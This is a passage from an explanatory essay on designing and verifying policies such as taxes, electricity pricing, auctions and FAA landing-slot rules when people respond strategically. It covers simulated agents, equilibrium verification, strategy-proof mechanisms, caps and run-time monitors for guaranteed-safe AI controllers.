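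An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), also tested a learned tax on people, who were recruited online and played in groups of four for real money. The learned taxes had scored 16 percent higher than Saez's formula on equality multiplied by productivity when the workers were simulated. The tax tested on people scored about the same as the formula on that measure, but higher on one that gives poorer players more weight.

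The test only roughly matched the simulation. The researchers turned off trading because they could not design an interface that people found usable, and they cut the income thresholds for each tax rate to a third because people earned less than the simulated workers. People also blocked one another's access to resources, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. In the simulation, the learned tax had spread income partly through trading, so the lack of trading may explain the tie just as well as any difference in how people behave.

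*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) turns the two-level idea into a general framework. The leader can be a government choosing taxes or a researcher adjusting a simulation until it matches real data. Each follower learns a rule for responding to whatever settings the leader chooses, so it doesn't need retraining when they change.

ADAGE improves each participant's behavior in turn while holding the others' fixed, so it matters whether that behavior is a single action or a rule. In the household example, if the operator held the households' action fixed at 100 MWh, it would cut the payment to zero, as before. If it holds their rule, x = 10r, fixed instead, it can still calculate how the amount x changes with the payment r. ADAGE only approximates the equilibrium, so its results lack the guarantee that an exact solution would have.

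Evans and colleagues used the framework to reproduce an experiment in which people forecast the price of a good and their forecasts determined the price. Prices swung more than they would have with perfectly rational forecasters. The leader adjusted the penalty simulated producers faced for processing information until their prices resembled the real ones. The average error was 0.005, compared with 0.013 for perfectly rational simulated producers. This shows that a best-response model can include imperfect reasoning. But the model was adjusted and evaluated using data from the same experiment, so the comparison does not test whether it can predict responses to a new rule.

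Language models can also simulate the participants. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), up to 100 copies of a small language model acted as workers, each with an invented biography, and another copy set their taxes. Welfare reached 90 percent of the estimated optimum when workers had 128 steps to adapt to each new tax, but 62 percent when they had 8. In another test, leaving out the instruction to settle on a successful tax lowered the result from 85 to 63 percent.

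Karten and colleagues matched the workers' skills to US census data on income. This makes the starting point realistic, but it does not show that the workers respond to a tax change as people would. Karten and colleagues also acknowledge that a larger or smaller language model could give different results. The one they used is far less capable than today's leading models. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes another language-model planner that increased equality with little loss of productivity, also in a simulation.

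### Proving properties of equilibria

Training can find a good policy but does not prove anything about it. Rational verification provides such proofs for systems whose participants pursue their own goals. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) defines it as checking which properties hold when the participants' strategies form an equilibrium. The properties are written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, and can include "the load never exceeds 100 MW" or "every car that asks for power eventually gets it."

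A participant's goal can be a statement of the same kind, or it can be a number, such as long-run average profit. The basic question is whether some equilibrium satisfies the property, but for safety the verifier must check whether any equilibrium violates it. The EVE software, described in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), can check whether a property holds in some equilibrium or in every one.

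These checks can take an extreme amount of computation. When goals and properties can be any statement in the standard version of the logic, the problem is complete for a class called 2EXPTIME, in which the work can grow like 2 to the power of 2<sup>n</sup>. For n = 5 that is about 4 billion steps, and for n = 6 it is about 18 quintillion. Gutierrez and colleagues show that the time needed grows only polynomially, for a fixed number of participants, if every goal and property has the form "if these things keep happening, then those things keep happening."

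These results assume that participants can see the full state of the system. When they can't, the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. That is a serious limitation for a power grid, where a household doesn't know what its neighbors are about to switch on.

Participants may also act at random, which Gutierrez and colleagues' strategies do not allow. Suppose two bus depots each need 60 MW for one of two hours at night, and their shared line can carry 100 MW. Both can charge if they choose different hours, but if they choose the same hour, the line trips and neither charges. Choosing different hours is an equilibrium. If each depot instead tosses a coin, the line trips half the time, but this is also an equilibrium because neither depot can do better when the other is equally likely to choose either hour.

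The PRISM-games software can analyze such cases. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes how it calculates the probability of an event, or an expected cost, when several participants act at once and chance affects what happens next. If there are several equilibria, it can select the one with the highest total payoff or the one with the smallest difference between payoffs. For the depots, the highest total comes from choosing different hours. This selection is optimistic because nothing makes the depots coordinate. The operator could help by announcing each depot's hour every night, and neither depot would then have a reason to ignore the announcement. PRISM-games can also search for equilibria that rely on such a public signal.

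Verification of this type is practical for small systems. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extended PRISM-games to cases where event probabilities are known only to within a range. Within two hours on an ordinary computer, the extended tool could solve models with more than 2 million states when two sides had directly opposed goals. The limit was about 400,000 states when each side had its own goal and the tool had to find equilibria. The number of actions available to each side seemed to affect solving time more than the number of states did.

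Two million states can describe only a small system, since 21 appliances that can each be on or off have about that many combinations. A modeler could treat thousands of similar households as one group, but the proof would then depend on how similar the households are.

### The followers' goals are assumptions too

He and Parker allow for uncertainty about what happens after each action, but as with the other methods, the modeler still has to specify what each participant wants. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) counts human users among the possible participants and assumes that participants pursue their objectives rationally.

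A small error in describing those objectives can change the result. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, three cars meet at an intersection. In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the second car yields and the others go. The second driver loses 5 points by yielding and would lose 1,000 by going at the same time as the others and crashing. If the driver is reckless and minds the crash only as much as losing 5.5 points, this equilibrium stays the same. At 4.5 points, yielding is no longer a best response, and in the new equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the second car goes and the other two yield.

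In the household example, an error has a more gradual effect. Suppose the operator extends its scheme to a second town, where shifting electricity use is twice as inconvenient, so households shift 5r MWh instead of 10r. The scheme's value is then 300r − 10r², and the best payment is £15, at which households shift 75 MWh and the scheme is worth £2,250. An operator that kept the first town's model would pay £10, expect a value of £3,000 and get £2,000.

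| Payment | Value if households shift 10r | Value if households shift 5r |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £10 | £3,000 | £2,000 |
| £15 | £2,250 | £2,250 |

Past data may not be enough to identify how participants respond to the payment. A record of 100 MWh at £10 fits both a response of 10r and one of 50 + 5r, and the best payment for the second is £7.50. The operator could tell the two apart by varying the payment slightly, as in the experiments with small price changes.

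The best reply to the objection is that a model with fixed behavior also makes an assumption about people, namely that they do not respond at all. In the table's second town, the operator loses £250 of a possible £2,250 by assuming the wrong response, but loses all of it by assuming no response.

Another reply is that goals are more stable than habits. Lucas's consumer spends differently when the rule for government payments changes, but still wants the same things. A model based on goals can therefore predict responses that don't appear in past data. But people with the same goals can respond at very different speeds. In *Can an AI agent hit a moving target?*, Shi (2022) simulated households that learn from experience as the money supply starts to grow faster. The households changed their behavior only after many periods, and they adapted sooner if they experimented more or had lived through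 an earlier change. A model that assumes an immediate best response would mispredict this transition even if it represented the households' goals correctly.

A model's list of the actions participants can take is harder to defend than its assumptions about their goals. A model in which California's power companies choose only their bids could predict withholding, but not a trade like Death Star.

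Uncertainty about the size of a response is easier to handle. If households shift anywhere from 5r to 10r, paying £15 is worth at least £2,250, so the operator only needs to know that the response lies in that range.

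## Guarantees that do not depend on predicting behavior

Best-response models replace a forecast of what people will do with an assumption about what they want. An operator can avoid relying on a single forecast by proving the policy safe for a range of responses, changing the rules so that people gain nothing by gaming them, or keeping the policy small and stopping it when something unexpected happens.

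### Proving safety for a whole set of responses

When Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling each person as a set of possible behaviors, they mean that the verifier must check the specification for every combination of behaviors in those sets. The modeler doesn't say how likely each one is. If B is the set of combinations and m<sub>b</sub> is the world model in which people behave as in b, the verifier calculates the worst case:

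min φ(π, m<sub>b</sub>) over all b in B

Adding behaviors to B makes the guarantee easier to believe but harder to obtain, because this minimum can only fall or stay the same.

Suppose the town's operator replaces hourly prices with a fixed night discount, and households will move between 0 and R megawatts (MW) of use from the evening to the night. The line can still carry 100 MW. In the evening, the worst case is that households move nothing and use 90 MW, leaving 10 MW for charging cars. At night, the worst case is that they move all R MW and use 70 + R MW, leaving 30 − R MW. The cars need 25 MW in total.

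| Largest shift allowed for (R) | Night room for cars | Charging the operator can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 25 MW | 25 MW |
| 15 MW | 15 MW | 25 MW |
| 20 MW | 10 MW | 20 MW |
| 30 MW | 0 MW | 10 MW |
| More than 30 MW | None | No policy passes |

The operator can allow for households unexpectedly shifting up to 15 MW of demand and still charge every car. With a 20 MW allowance, a fifth of the charging doesn't happen, even on nights when households shift nothing. Above 30 MW, households could overload the line by themselves, so the verifier rejects every schedule.

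The set must also contain the responses to whichever policy the operator chooses. Under hourly prices, households moved 12.5 MW when all the cars charged at night, but they would move 22.5 MW if only 15 MW of cars charged then. An operator who saw the first figure, set R to 15 and scheduled 15 MW of night charging would overload the line even though the proof was correct. An upper bound on the sensitivity ε would help, but past data rarely provide one.

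### Whether such bounds are empty

Critics doubt that this works where people are involved, because any range wide enough to be correct may be too wide to be useful. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), a talk, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that even with a proof relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, supports formal verification as one method among several but would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

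Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate whether the temperature is 20 or 49, and it may be enough for a safety proof. In Ammann's biological example, a laboratory wants to guarantee that a virus can't infect humans. Without simulating a human body, it could check whether any protein from the virus can get it into a human cell, and reject every virus that might get in. Ammann accepts that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which is the same kind of loss as the town's uncharged cars.

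Ammann also concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers makes those actions predictable in aggregate. Ammann considers electrical grids and supply chains a good fit.

But the law of large numbers requires people to act more or less independently, and a price signal can prevent that. Suppose the town has 5,000 homes, each with up to 3 kilowatts of appliances that could run at night. If each home tossed its own coin to decide whether to run them all, the total would be close to 7.5 MW and would exceed 8 MW about once in a million nights. If a discount starts at midnight and every home's software responds by turning everything on, the total is 15 MW. A verifier that checks every combination includes this case, but one that relies on averages may leave it out.

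In this example, the appliances set a useful bound of 15 MW, which doesn't depend on any theory of how people think. Critics have a stronger case where no equipment sets a limit, as with schemes like Death Star that a trader might invent.

### Rules under which honesty pays

Strategic behavior depends partly on the rule, so the operator can try changing the rule. The factory in the first section planned to use 12 megawatt-hours (MWh), announced 20 and collected a payment for cutting 8. Suppose the operator instead makes the factory buy the amount it announces, and buys back whatever the factory doesn't use at the same price. The factory then gains nothing by announcing 20 instead of 12, and the operator doesn't need to predict what it will announce.

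The best-known rule of this kind is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analyzed in 1961. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bus depot values an hour of charging at £100. If the highest rival bid is £70, an honest bid of £100 wins and the depot pays £70. Bidding £80 would not lower that price, and bidding £60 would lose the auction. If the highest rival bid is £120, the depot could win only by paying £120 for an hour it values at £100. No bidder can do better than to bid honestly, whatever the others bid, so the rule is called strategy-proof.

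Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to many goods in the 1970s. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, the operator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other participants. When the operator is buying, each seller receives the cost that its presence saves.

On the 880 MW day in the California example, the other companies could meet demand without Firm A at a cost of $66,000. With Firm A, they supply 600 MW at a cost of $24,000. Firm A receives the difference, $42,000, for power that costs it $12,800 to produce, so its profit is $29,200. If Firm A withheld its $60 plant, the others would spend $36,000. Firm A's payment would fall to $30,000 and its profit to $22,000.

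The next table compares what buyers pay for the hour, assuming that the other plants belong to many small companies and that the VCG auction counts each megawatt-hour of unmet demand as a cost of $750.

| | 880 MW day | 1,150 MW day |
|---|---|---|
| Single price, everyone bids at cost | $52,800 | $172,500 |
| Single price, Firm A bids strategically | $131,120 | $862,500 |
| VCG auction | $78,000 | $322,500 |

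Firm A's profit of $29,200 is slightly more than the $28,920 it could make by manipulating the single price. The VCG auction doesn't take away Firm A's market power. But the firm can no longer raise the price that other sellers receive, so buyers pay much less in total.

### When strategy-proof rules fail

The proof that honesty is best in a VCG auction assumes that participants know what the goods are worth to them and care only about what they get and what they pay. It also assumes that the operator finds the best allocation, which can take too much computation when people bid on combinations of goods. If the operator uses an approximation instead, bidders may gain by lying. People also have to recognize that honesty is best, and in laboratory second-price auctions they often bid more than the item is worth to them.

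A strategy-proof rule ensures that no participant gains by misreporting alone, but several may still gain by agreeing to misreport together. Suppose three depots value an hour at £100, £90 and £40. The first normally pays £90. If the second agrees to bid nothing, the first pays £40, and the two can share the £50 saving. The second depot has no reason to break the agreement, since it would have to outbid the first and pay £100 for an hour worth £90 to it.

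Collusion can be worse with many goods. Suppose one company values two charging hours together at £100, and two small depots each value one hour at £10. If everyone bids honestly, the company wins both hours and pays £20. If each depot instead bids £100 for one hour, each wins an hour. Both depots pay nothing, because the other depot's bid alone matches the company's, so neither appears to cause any loss. One firm could do the same by bidding under two names. The operator therefore has to know who controls each bidder, and California's regulator did not know this.

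An auction that is strategy-proof when held once may not be when it is repeated, because a bid can affect later prices. Suppose a depot bids its true value of £100, wins at £40, and the operator uses that bid to set a minimum price of £90 for next year. The depot would have done better to bid £50. An AI system that retrains on past bids could create this incentive to underbid without anyone intending it. Bidders who meet every day can also take turns winning at low prices.

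Computers can check proofs of these guarantees. In *Computer-Aided Verification for Mechanism Design* (2016), Gilles Barthe and colleagues gave the first formal verification that bidding honestly is each participant's best choice in the VCG auction, and they point out that bidders then don't have to check the argument themselves. In *Sound Auction Specification and Implementation* (2015), Marco Caminati and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that a VCG auction allocates all the goods at prices that are never negative, then generated working code from the verified design. Such proofs cover every possible bid by the other participants, so they don't require a forecast of bidding. They do not cover side agreements or next year's minimum price unless the model includes them.

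### Rules that are almost strategy-proof in large markets

Many practical rules are not strategy-proof but come close when there are many participants. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish called this property "strategy-proof in the large". *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022) restates their definition. Roughly, for any tolerance τ above zero and any distribution of other people's reports in which every type of report is possible, there is a market size beyond which

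expected gain from misreporting ≤ τ

The condition allows a small gain from misreporting, and it averages over what others might report. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) describes it as weaker than full strategy-proofness but stronger than requiring honesty to be a best response when everyone else is honest. One rule that meets it gives people equal budgets of artificial money to spend on scarce goods, such as university courses. In a small group, a person can sometimes gain by misreporting, but in a large group a single report hardly changes the prices.

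Of two common electricity auctions, the single-price auction is strategy-proof in the large and the pay-as-bid auction is not. Suppose a small generator has costs of £40 and expects the highest accepted offer to be £60. In the single-price auction, every seller receives the highest accepted offer, so the generator receives £60 if it offers £40, and its offer will almost never set the price. In the pay-as-bid auction, each seller receives its own offer, so the generator should ask for about £59, however large the market is.

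*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) explains that averaging over other people's reports can hide cases where honesty is far from optimal. A stricter test requires honesty to be nearly optimal for every possible set of reports by others, and single-price auctions fail it. Suppose the last generator needed has costs of £60 and the next-cheapest offer is £150. That generator can raise the price by almost £90, even in a market with thousands of sellers. Such gaps may be rare, but they become more likely when capacity is short. The same paper notes that all these definitions assume people will settle for a nearly optimal strategy. A trading program designed to find small gains may not settle for one.

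According to *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018), large-market results also give no guarantee for small and medium-sized markets, and some hold only if there is enough randomness in supply or demand. If a congested part of a grid has three suppliers, it is a small market, even if the whole grid serves millions of people.

### Landing slots in bad weather

US air traffic managers changed a rule that had given airlines a reason to hide information. When a storm reduces the number of planes that can land at an airport, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds flights at their departure airports and gives each one a later landing slot. Until the late 1990s, it ranked flights by the most recent estimates of when they would arrive.

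Suppose an airport normally receives one flight a minute, and from noon a storm cuts this to one every two minutes. A flight scheduled for 12:30 has 30 flights ahead of it and gets the 1:00 slot. The airline then finds a mechanical fault that will keep the plane from arriving before 12:45. The plane can still make the 1:00 slot, so the airline does better by not reporting the fault. If it did report it, the old rule would treat the flight as a 12:45 arrival and move it to 1:30.

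Airlines also had little reason to report cancellations early. An airline that canceled a flight gave up its slot, and any benefit went to the next flights in line, which often belonged to a competitor. As a result, slots could go unused while other planes waited on the ground.

In 1998 the FAA began using ration-by-schedule, which assigns slots according to the original timetable. The flight in the example was due at 12:30, so it keeps the 1:00 slot whatever the airline reports about the fault. An airline that cancels a flight also keeps the slot and can use it for another of its flights.

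If an airline cancels a flight and none of its other flights can use the slot, a procedure called compression trades the slot for a later one. Suppose the canceled flight had the 1:00 slot, and the airline's next flight, now assigned to 1:40, can't arrive before 1:10. Compression moves each of the five flights in the slots from 1:02 to 1:10 two minutes earlier, and the airline's next flight takes the vacated 1:10 slot. Because the airline reported the cancellation, that flight lands half an hour earlier.

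The FAA removed the penalty for reporting delays by basing each slot on a timetable that the airline had published before the storm, so it didn't have to forecast how often airlines would hide delays. The rule didn't need a formal proof to work. Researchers involved in the program reported that airlines gave earlier notice of cancellations afterward, though the airlines also got new data links at about the same time.

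Ration-by-schedule doesn't account for how much each delay costs, so a full plane with many connecting passengers gets no priority over a nearly empty one from another airline. Airlines can also still game the rule in some ways. In *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (2017), James Schummer and Azar Abizada showed that giving airlines good reasons to report delays and cancellations conflicts with always allocating slots efficiently, and they proposed rules with better incentives than the FAA's.

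### Capping and expanding a policy

An operator can also limit how much harm a wrong model could do. Worden gives the example of a steam locomotive, whose safety case doesn't have to cover streets, fields or beaches because the locomotive stays on its rails. Similarly, capping how much a policy may buy or sell means the operator no longer needs to know how the market responds to larger trades.

The cap still depends on an upper limit for the price slope. In the battery example, a fleet of 75 MW kept the error in the price spread to £3 when both slopes were £0.02. If the evening slope could be as high as £0.20, the cap would have to be

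3 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 13.6 MW

so an owner who wants protection in the rare tight hours has to leave most of the fleet idle in the calm ones. The cap must also apply to the combined trades of everyone running similar software.

Staged expansion can recover some of the benefit lost under a cap. Suppose all the cars charge at night, bringing the load to 95 MW, and the town offers its night discount to groups of 500 homes, each of which can add at most 1.5 MW. A worst-case proof made in advance would allow three groups, for a load of 99.5 MW. If the operator adds one group at a time, it only needs to know that the next group will fit, so it can continue whenever the measured load is 98.5 MW or less. If each group actually adds 0.5 MW, the operator can enroll eight groups before stopping.

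This works only if the earlier groups have finished responding. As in a short experiment, the slowest responses may come later, and a firm that has found a flaw in the rules may wait until the scheme is big enough to be worth exploiting. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Short periods give people less time to respond before the next check. But checking again with new data doesn't help if each new policy changes behavior again, as happened with the town's four failed schedules.

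### Monitors and backups

A guarantee holds only while the model behind it is right, and a run-time monitor checks this by comparing what is happening with what the proof assumed. A monitor is therefore useful even for a system with a guarantee, though critics of guaranteed-safe AI object that a real guarantee would make one unnecessary. Ammann's 2026 thesis describes monitoring as an additional layer of defense. For some future uses in fields such as energy and transport, the thesis proposes certifying the main controller, the monitor and a backup controller together.

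The backup has to be a working system in its own right. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is driving. They suggest giving the backup a smaller set of safety requirements and a world model with weaker assumptions.

Ammann describes a design called black-box simplex, in which the verifier proves only that a backup controller could still rescue the system after the next two steps or so. It doesn't have to prove that the main controller is always safe, because the backup takes over if the main controller is about to leave the region where a rescue is possible.

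The alarm must sound early enough for the backup to act:

alarm level = limit − (fastest possible increase × delay)

If the town's night load can rise by up to 0.8 MW a minute, and it takes five minutes to read the meters and stop the cars from charging, the alarm has to sound at 96 MW to keep the load within the line's 100 MW limit. The operator therefore cannot use the last 4 MW of capacity. If thousands of chargers start within the same minute, the load could pass both the alarm level and the limit before the next reading.

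Some responses are too slow for a monitor to catch in time. Once a household has bought a battery or a shop has closed, stopping the policy doesn't reverse it. Other harms, such as the cold store's higher bills, never appear in the readings.

The backup can also change behavior. Stopping the cars protects the town's line on the first night, but if hourly prices continue, households soon use the capacity the cars freed, as they did under each failed schedule. A backup that has to work for a month therefore also needs an assumption about how people behave. Here, it should end the hourly prices as well as stop the cars.

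Identical backup procedures can make an emergency worse. Suppose the ten 50 MW battery fleets all stop selling when the evening price leaves its expected range. Withdrawing 500 MW raises the price by £10 in a calm hour and by £100 in a tight one. Each operator is following its safety procedure, just as the funds that sold in August 2007 were following theirs.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | What the operator must know | What it costs |
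|---|---|---|
| Proof for a set of responses | A range that contains every response to the chosen policy | Capacity held back for cases that may never happen |
| Strategy-proof rule | What participants value and who controls each of them | Higher payments to firms with market power, or a less efficient allocation |
| Caps, stages and monitors | How fast conditions can worsen, what to measure and which backup will work | Idle capacity, slower expansion and any harm done before the alarm |

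The right choice depends on what limits the response. Appliance ratings give a usable range for household responses, but no similar rating limits the strategies a trading firm can invent, so changing the payment rule is more promising for trading firms. If the operator can't bound the response or remove the incentive, it can only use caps and monitoring, and it should keep the policy small enough that a late alarm would allow little damage.
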